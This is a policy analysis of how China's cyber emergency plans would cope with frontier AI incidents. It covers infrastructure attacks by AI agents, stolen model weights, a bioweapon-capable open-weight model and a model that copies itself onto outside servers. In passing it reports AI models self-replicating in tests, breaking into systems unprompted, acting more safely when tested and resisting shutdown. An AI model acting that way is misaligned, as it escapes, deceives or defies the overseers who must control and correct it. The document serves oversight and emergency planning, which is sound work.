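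Such a body would have to win the cooperation of the CAC, MIIT, the police and the state security ministry, which already compete with each other. All four have an interest in AI, and each would want either to control the new body or to stop it from interfering. Until it had duty officers and legal powers, it would have to ask the cyber agencies to act for it in an emergency. For the first few years, it would probably be an advisory centre that could warn that a model is dangerous but would depend on others to cut the model off.

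Official priorities do not favour a new body either. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control by human-level AI as a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely soon. The escapes of 2026 have since weakened the case that it is unlikely soon. Version 3.0 of the Framework suggests that TC260 has noticed, but the committee responded mainly by updating its guidance.

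### Tests led by developers and laboratories

Another option is to leave the monitoring to the people who can test models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, released a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight. A model may face limits on release or further development if it crosses a red line, for instance by making it easier to obtain harmful biological agents.

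Laboratories can find dangers that no network sensor would detect. The Shanghai laboratory placed 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden overload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers designed the situations to draw out this behaviour, so the result does not mean that half of all models would try it in ordinary use. Emergency planners would still want this information before a model escapes.

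In CAICT's tests of 15 Chinese open-source coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk.

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests leading models and tracks how their risks change. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching version 2.0 of the platform in July, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. The direction is worrying, though some of the rise might come from changes between platform versions.

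The platform is a useful source of early warnings, and its independence from developers is an advantage, but it is too slow to serve as an alarm. The first-quarter report came out on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended. In addition, no one is obliged to act when a model crosses a threshold. Concordia AI can publish a result but cannot suspend a service, and it probably cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

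Developers can test their unreleased models, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. In the state television report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a way to address this conflict of interest, in which companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. This would take longer than self-assessment alone, but it would identify problems much sooner than waiting for an accident.

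AI testing and the cybersecurity emergency system could work together fairly easily, because the CAC already registers AI services and houses the National Cybersecurity Emergency Office. Suppose a developer found on a Friday evening that its new model could plan and carry out an attack on a power grid. A short rule could require the developer to call the emergency office within four hours, keep the model offline and let an approved laboratory repeat the test over the weekend. Meanwhile, the office could warn grid operators about the weaknesses the model had used. The office would need someone on duty that night who understood the test result, but the published guidance does not provide for this.

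## Where the cyber system fits a frontier AI emergency and where it fails

In some AI emergencies, the national emergency office would hardly need anyone who can interpret a model's test results. For example, if hackers use AI to shut down a power station, engineers still restart it in the usual way. The office would need that expertise more if a model could coach someone in making a weapon, because there may be no damaged system to restore.

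The table rates five steps in each of four hypothetical emergencies under the rules in force in December 2026. "Works" means existing bodies could carry out the step, "partly" means they could do so only late or in some cases, and "fails" means nobody has the task or nobody could do it.

| Step | AI-driven attack on infrastructure | Theft of a model's parameters | Open-weight model that helps with biological weapons | Model that copies itself to outside servers |
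|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Works: operators notice the damage | Partly: the developer may notice a large transfer | Fails: only a test would find it | Partly: the developer or a host may notice |
| Report | Works: within 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Partly: depends on the loss and the type of data | Fails: nobody has a clear duty | Partly: only after enough damage |
| Grade | Works: the thresholds fit | Partly: by the loss, whatever the danger | Fails: no network or data has suffered | Fails: the grade starts too low |
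| Contain | Partly: victims can disconnect, but the attackers keep the model | Partly: only until the thief shares the file | Fails: nobody can recall the copies | Partly: on known servers in China |
| Recover | Works: restore, repair and review | Partly: better security, but the thief's copy still runs | Fails: old copies stay dangerous | Partly: a hidden copy may remain |

### An AI-driven attack on infrastructure

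Suppose criminals set several hundred AI agents to break into water companies in four provinces, and pumps begin to stop. The companies' engineers would notice the failures whatever the cause, and CNCERT may detect a surge of scanning, as it did with WannaCry. But AI agents can rewrite their code for each target, so lists of known malicious files would catch fewer of them.

The reporting rules are the same whether a person or an agent entered the commands. If the water systems are critical infrastructure, the companies have an hour to report and the CAC should know by 3.30 a.m. A complete stoppage becomes a serious incident after one hour and an extremely serious one after six. Those thresholds are slow for an attack at machine speed, but officials can issue a red warning before the sixth hour.

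Containment is only partly possible. The companies can disconnect their systems, and telecoms regulators can have addresses blocked. If the agents run on a commercial model, its developer could close the criminals' account, but the 2017 plan has no procedure for requesting this. If they run on an open-weight model on the criminals' own machines, there is no account to close. This second case is becoming more likely. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short time before today's best hacking abilities may be available without the same safeguards. Lawfare reported in July that a joint American and British evaluation had put the open-weight Kimi K3 about six months behind leading American models.

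Recovery is familiar work. Engineers restore the control systems from backups and close the flaws, and officials hold the 30-day review. The reviewers can still find out how the agents got in, even if they never learn what the criminals told the agents to do.

### Theft of a model's parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards.

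Copying the whole file in one night would probably stand out in the developer's traffic records, but copying it over six weeks or carrying it out on a disk might not. CNCERT would see little more than an encrypted transfer between two machines. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists flaws in chips and in job-scheduling software as possible routes for such a theft.

The developer then has to decide whether it must report the theft. It still has its copy and can keep selling the service, so it could argue that its direct loss is below the reporting threshold. The duty would be clearer if the authorities had classified the parameters as important data. Either way, a stolen model that can break into power grids could receive the same grade as one that can't, if they cost the same to train.

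If someone steals a model's weights, police can arrest the thief and seize the disks, and hosting companies can take down posted copies. They have to act before other people download the weights, because after that the theft is much like an open-weight release. The developer can change its passwords and repair its systems, but this doesn't make the stolen copies any less capable.

Chinese officials have discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese companies' proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Tougher penalties could deter some thieves, but they could also make a careless developer more reluctant to admit a leak. They would not by themselves add a reporting deadline or a better way to grade the theft.

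### An open-weight model that helps with biological weapons

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model's parameters, and a month later a university team finds that a modified version reliably helps beginners make a dangerous virus. In a collection of papers published by CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, Xiao Qian described a RAND study that lends some support to this scenario. RAND's researchers questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and found they could give fairly accurate technical guidance on producing a live virus. Such guidance is still far from a weapon, but the models were already old when RAND published the study in December 2025.

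No network sensor would have found the problem. The university team could tell the developer, call the 12387 hotline or publish a paper, but the 2025 measures do not require any of these steps. Li Qiang, a legal scholar writing in the same collection, lists the Biosecurity Law among the laws that require reporting systems. Health officials might therefore have a reporting channel once someone had handled a pathogen, but it less clearly covers a test result on a computer. The finding also has no incident grade, because the model has not harmed any network or data.

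Hosting sites could remove the file, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it, so containment would have to happen in the physical world. Qi Haotian of Peking University argued in the CISS collection that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when laboratory oversight is weak, people can obtain materials across borders, and practical know-how circulates online. Suppliers, laboratories, health officials and the police could address these conditions. CNCERT could help find the download sites, but its role would be minor.

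The developer could make its next model safer, but the old one would still be in circulation. The 2017 plan's review would never begin, because it starts after a response under the plan ends, and there would have been no such response.

### A model that copies itself to outside servers

Suppose a model copies itself to servers at several cloud companies against its developer's wishes but has not yet damaged anything. The developer may discover this in its logs, or a cloud company may notice an account behaving strangely. Zhang and colleagues want cloud companies to look for such copying, but neither the 2017 plan nor the 2025 measures requires them to.

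The servers' owners would have to report a break-in that did enough damage, but they would not have to report a copy of the model running on properly rented servers. The incident would start at the lowest grade, or with no grade, when the model would be easiest to stop. By the time the copies had done enough harm to trigger a level I response, there could be many more of them to find.

The cyber system is most useful for containment. A cloud company can switch off a server, and telecoms regulators can order carriers to cut off an address. MIIT's 2017 threat rules cover anything that threatens cybersecurity, which probably includes a self-copying model. These powers don't extend beyond China, so CNCERT would have to ask foreign teams for help with servers abroad.

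It would also be hard to know when the emergency was over. During WannaCry, officials could watch the number of attacks fall from day to day, because infected machines kept contacting others. A copy of an AI model that showed no detectable activity would give them nothing to count. Someone would have to decide how many uneventful days were enough to declare the emergency over, and the developer might be the only one able to advise them.

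### Measuring abilities

CNCERT's sensors record traffic and cannot measure what a model can do, but many AI emergencies could reach officials as ordinary cyber incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health institute's portal, a response team would have recognised both as intrusions. It could also recognise the attack on the water companies, or a model breaking into the servers it copies itself to. But an intrusion is a late sign that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI took about two months to notice the Australian one.

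Tests could give an earlier warning, but they have weaknesses too. In its January 2026 blue paper, CAICT wrote that nobody can predict exactly which abilities will emerge as a model grows, and that test results are hard to reproduce because they depend so much on the setting. It also cited research in which models behaved more safely when they were being tested. The remedies it described include misleading a model about whether it is being tested and hiding a dangerous task inside an ordinary one.

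CAICT's published testing has sometimes been much narrower. ChinAI found that the institute's April 2024 safety benchmark included topics such as power-seeking by models, while the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). An official who relied on that update would not have learned whether a model could attack a hospital.

### Warning before the damage

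An unreleased model has no incident grade, because it has not yet damaged anything. But a warning is most useful before release, when the developer can still keep the model offline and potential victims have time to prepare.

The wording of the 2017 plan answers this objection well. A colour-coded warning can be issued for an incident that "may occur", before any damage is done. If a test showed that a new model could disable power grids across the country, the national emergency office could issue a red warning the same night. For models with strong hacking skills, the problem is therefore mostly how the plan is used in practice. The wording does not help with biological weapons, because the threatened event still has to be a cyber incident.

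Officials would also need a way to turn a test result into a warning colour. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* that existing schemes for grading the risks of language models are fragmented. They propose scoring each risk with a modified version of DREAD, a method from software security, and sorting the risks into high, medium and low. This suits a warning better than the CAC's thresholds do, because it rates a risk before it has caused a loss. But the three levels do not match the plan's four colours, so someone would still have to decide when a high risk warrants a red warning.

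Other governments' deadlines show the same trade-off between speed and scope. Zhang and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. China's limits of one to four hours are far shorter. But California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even before anyone is hurt. The Chinese rules have no equivalent for a dangerous model that has not yet caused a cyber incident.

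### Recalling a released model

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall a model after release and that users can get around its safeguards by retraining it or writing clever prompts. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges the same weakness and adds that nobody can update or repair every copy. Xiao points out in the CISS collection that developers also lose track of how people use the model, which makes misuse harder to investigate.

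Replacing a dangerous AI model is harder than patching ordinary software because someone trying to make a weapon benefits from keeping the old model, while people with vulnerable computers benefit from a patch. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 faded even though nobody could force every owner of Windows XP to install one. There is also no equivalent of blocking port 445 for a model on an offline computer.

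The main decision therefore has to come before release, and Beijing has been moving in that direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging three-tier approach. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. In July, according to CNAS (2026), the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which AI Safety in China described as "not the end of open weight".

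Officials have so far tolerated the release of very capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable. The planned limits also mainly target foreign users. Keeping a model inside China would do little to stop someone in Chengdu from using it to design a virus, unless the developer also restricted who could use it there. Xiao's suggestion is more useful here. Developers would release general reasoning skills but restrict everyone's access to models with a demonstrated ability to help with weapons.

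### Getting evidence from the developer

When a bank is hacked, investigators can examine the bank's own servers, but after an AI incident much of the best evidence may be with the model's developer. The developer has the test results and possibly the prompts and a record of the model's actions, while the victim sees only the effects. CAICT notes that a business using someone else's model often knows little about the model's data or parameters and can only add protections around it. A hospital whose AI assistant started deleting records could switch it off, but would probably have to ask the developer why it happened.

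Like AI developers, power companies hold the main evidence about their own accidents, and the 2025 measures require them to share it. The authorities could require the same of AI developers, and have them report near misses and alarming test results too.

CAICT found that the industry has no shared platform for information about AI risks and no common process for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing them. Li reports in the CISS collection that the industry has begun drafting standards for describing and sharing information about threats. These standards should help companies recognise when they face the same attack, but would not by themselves make a company share an embarrassing discovery.

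Official incident reviews give developers another reason not to report. A review under the 2017 plan identifies who was responsible and recommends penalties. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. Similarly, under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. China could offer some protection to developers that report early and still penalize real negligence.

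### Content that falls outside the plan

The 2017 plan leaves information-content incidents to a separate plan, even though content is the main concern of China's AI rules. Zhang and colleagues cite one study that found this emphasis throughout the rules, and another that found control of information at the top of the government's unstated ranking of risks. Testing follows the same pattern. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT observed in its November 2025 report that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. The people with the most practice judging a chatbot's answers may therefore not be the ones who run the cyber emergency system.

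The cyber plan is hard to apply to dangerous answers because it requires harm to a network, system or data. Its definition of an incident includes software defects, and a safeguard that fails to block advice on weapons is arguably a defect, but the plan treats defects only as a possible cause of that harm. Stretching the definition to cover dangerous answers would also let officials treat any unwelcome political answer as a cyber emergency, which is a good reason not to do it.

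The content system could still help, because chatbot providers already filter their models' answers for banned material and could use the same staff and software to look for instructions on weapons. This would work on a public chatbot whose provider sees the conversation, but not on an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT is MIIT's research institute, so its ranking of loss of control as a medium-low priority gives some idea of how people close to the regulators think. CAICT considered severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and it judged maturity low for loss of control. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, despite being much less severe, because they were likely and the technology was mature.

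This method makes sense for a company deciding what to fix this month. It is less suitable for emergency planning, which exists largely to prepare for rare disasters. CAICT partly recognised this, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control despite the low ranking.

The escapes of 2026 suggest that two of CAICT's three factors, the maturity of the technology and the likelihood of the risk, are higher than it assumed a year earlier. CAICT's method gives high priority to a risk that has severe consequences and already appears in current systems. The escapes so far have been much smaller than the human-level AI takeover that CAICT had in mind, so they don't prove that the whole category is a high priority. But a "medium-low" rating is hard to defend for a model that attacks real systems without being told to.

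CAICT's January 2026 blue paper had already gone further than the November ranking. People from MIIT and the police ministry helped write it, according to ChinAI. The paper listed "technical loss of control" among the problems that static defences and later patches cannot handle, and cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests. It also called for a shift from fighting known flaws to dealing with unknown risks.

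The blue paper's best-known criticism, that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly, should be applied to the 2017 plan with care, because CAICT was writing mainly for companies and did not assess the plan. The criticism applies well to a released model that helps with biological weapons, for which the cyber system has almost no useful procedure. It applies much less to the attack on the water companies, where the response would still rely mostly on backups, duty officers and blocked addresses.

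### The smallest additions that would help

Most of these gaps do not require a new agency. These are the smallest changes that would deal with each:

- **Unseen abilities.** The CAC could require developers to report dangerous test results through 12387 within four hours. The form would need only a few extra lines about the test and who has access to the model. The rule would still miss any ability that nobody tested for.
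- **Late grades.** TC260 could write a one-page annex that connects test results with warning colours. For example, a model that could disable a copy of a regional power grid without human help might justify an orange warning while it was still in the laboratory, and a red one if it got out.
- **Stolen parameters.** The CAC could add one test to its grading guide, so that the theft of a model with dangerous abilities counts as at least serious, whatever the financial loss.
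- **Self-copying models.** MIIT could name them in its 2017 threat rules and require cloud companies to report one even if the account is paid up and nothing is broken. For copies abroad, CNCERT would need an agreed duty contact in each country with large data centres.
- **The developer's evidence.** A short rule could make developers keep records of tests and of their agents' actions for six months, and name someone who can explain them at any hour. It should also promise that officials will not use a prompt and honest report as the sole ground for a penalty.
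- **Excluded content.** The central Party commission could send all cases of AI help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure to the national emergency office first. The office would then bring in health officials or the police. Limiting the rule to these cases would keep ordinary rumours out of the emergency system.
- **Open-weight releases.** The CAC could require a second laboratory to repeat the tests for weapons and hacking before a developer publishes a frontier model's parameters. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 suggests that developers could live with this. For a dangerous model that is already public, the best available addition is an agreement with health officials to tighten checks on biological orders as soon as someone confirms the danger. No change to the cyber rules would bring back the copies.
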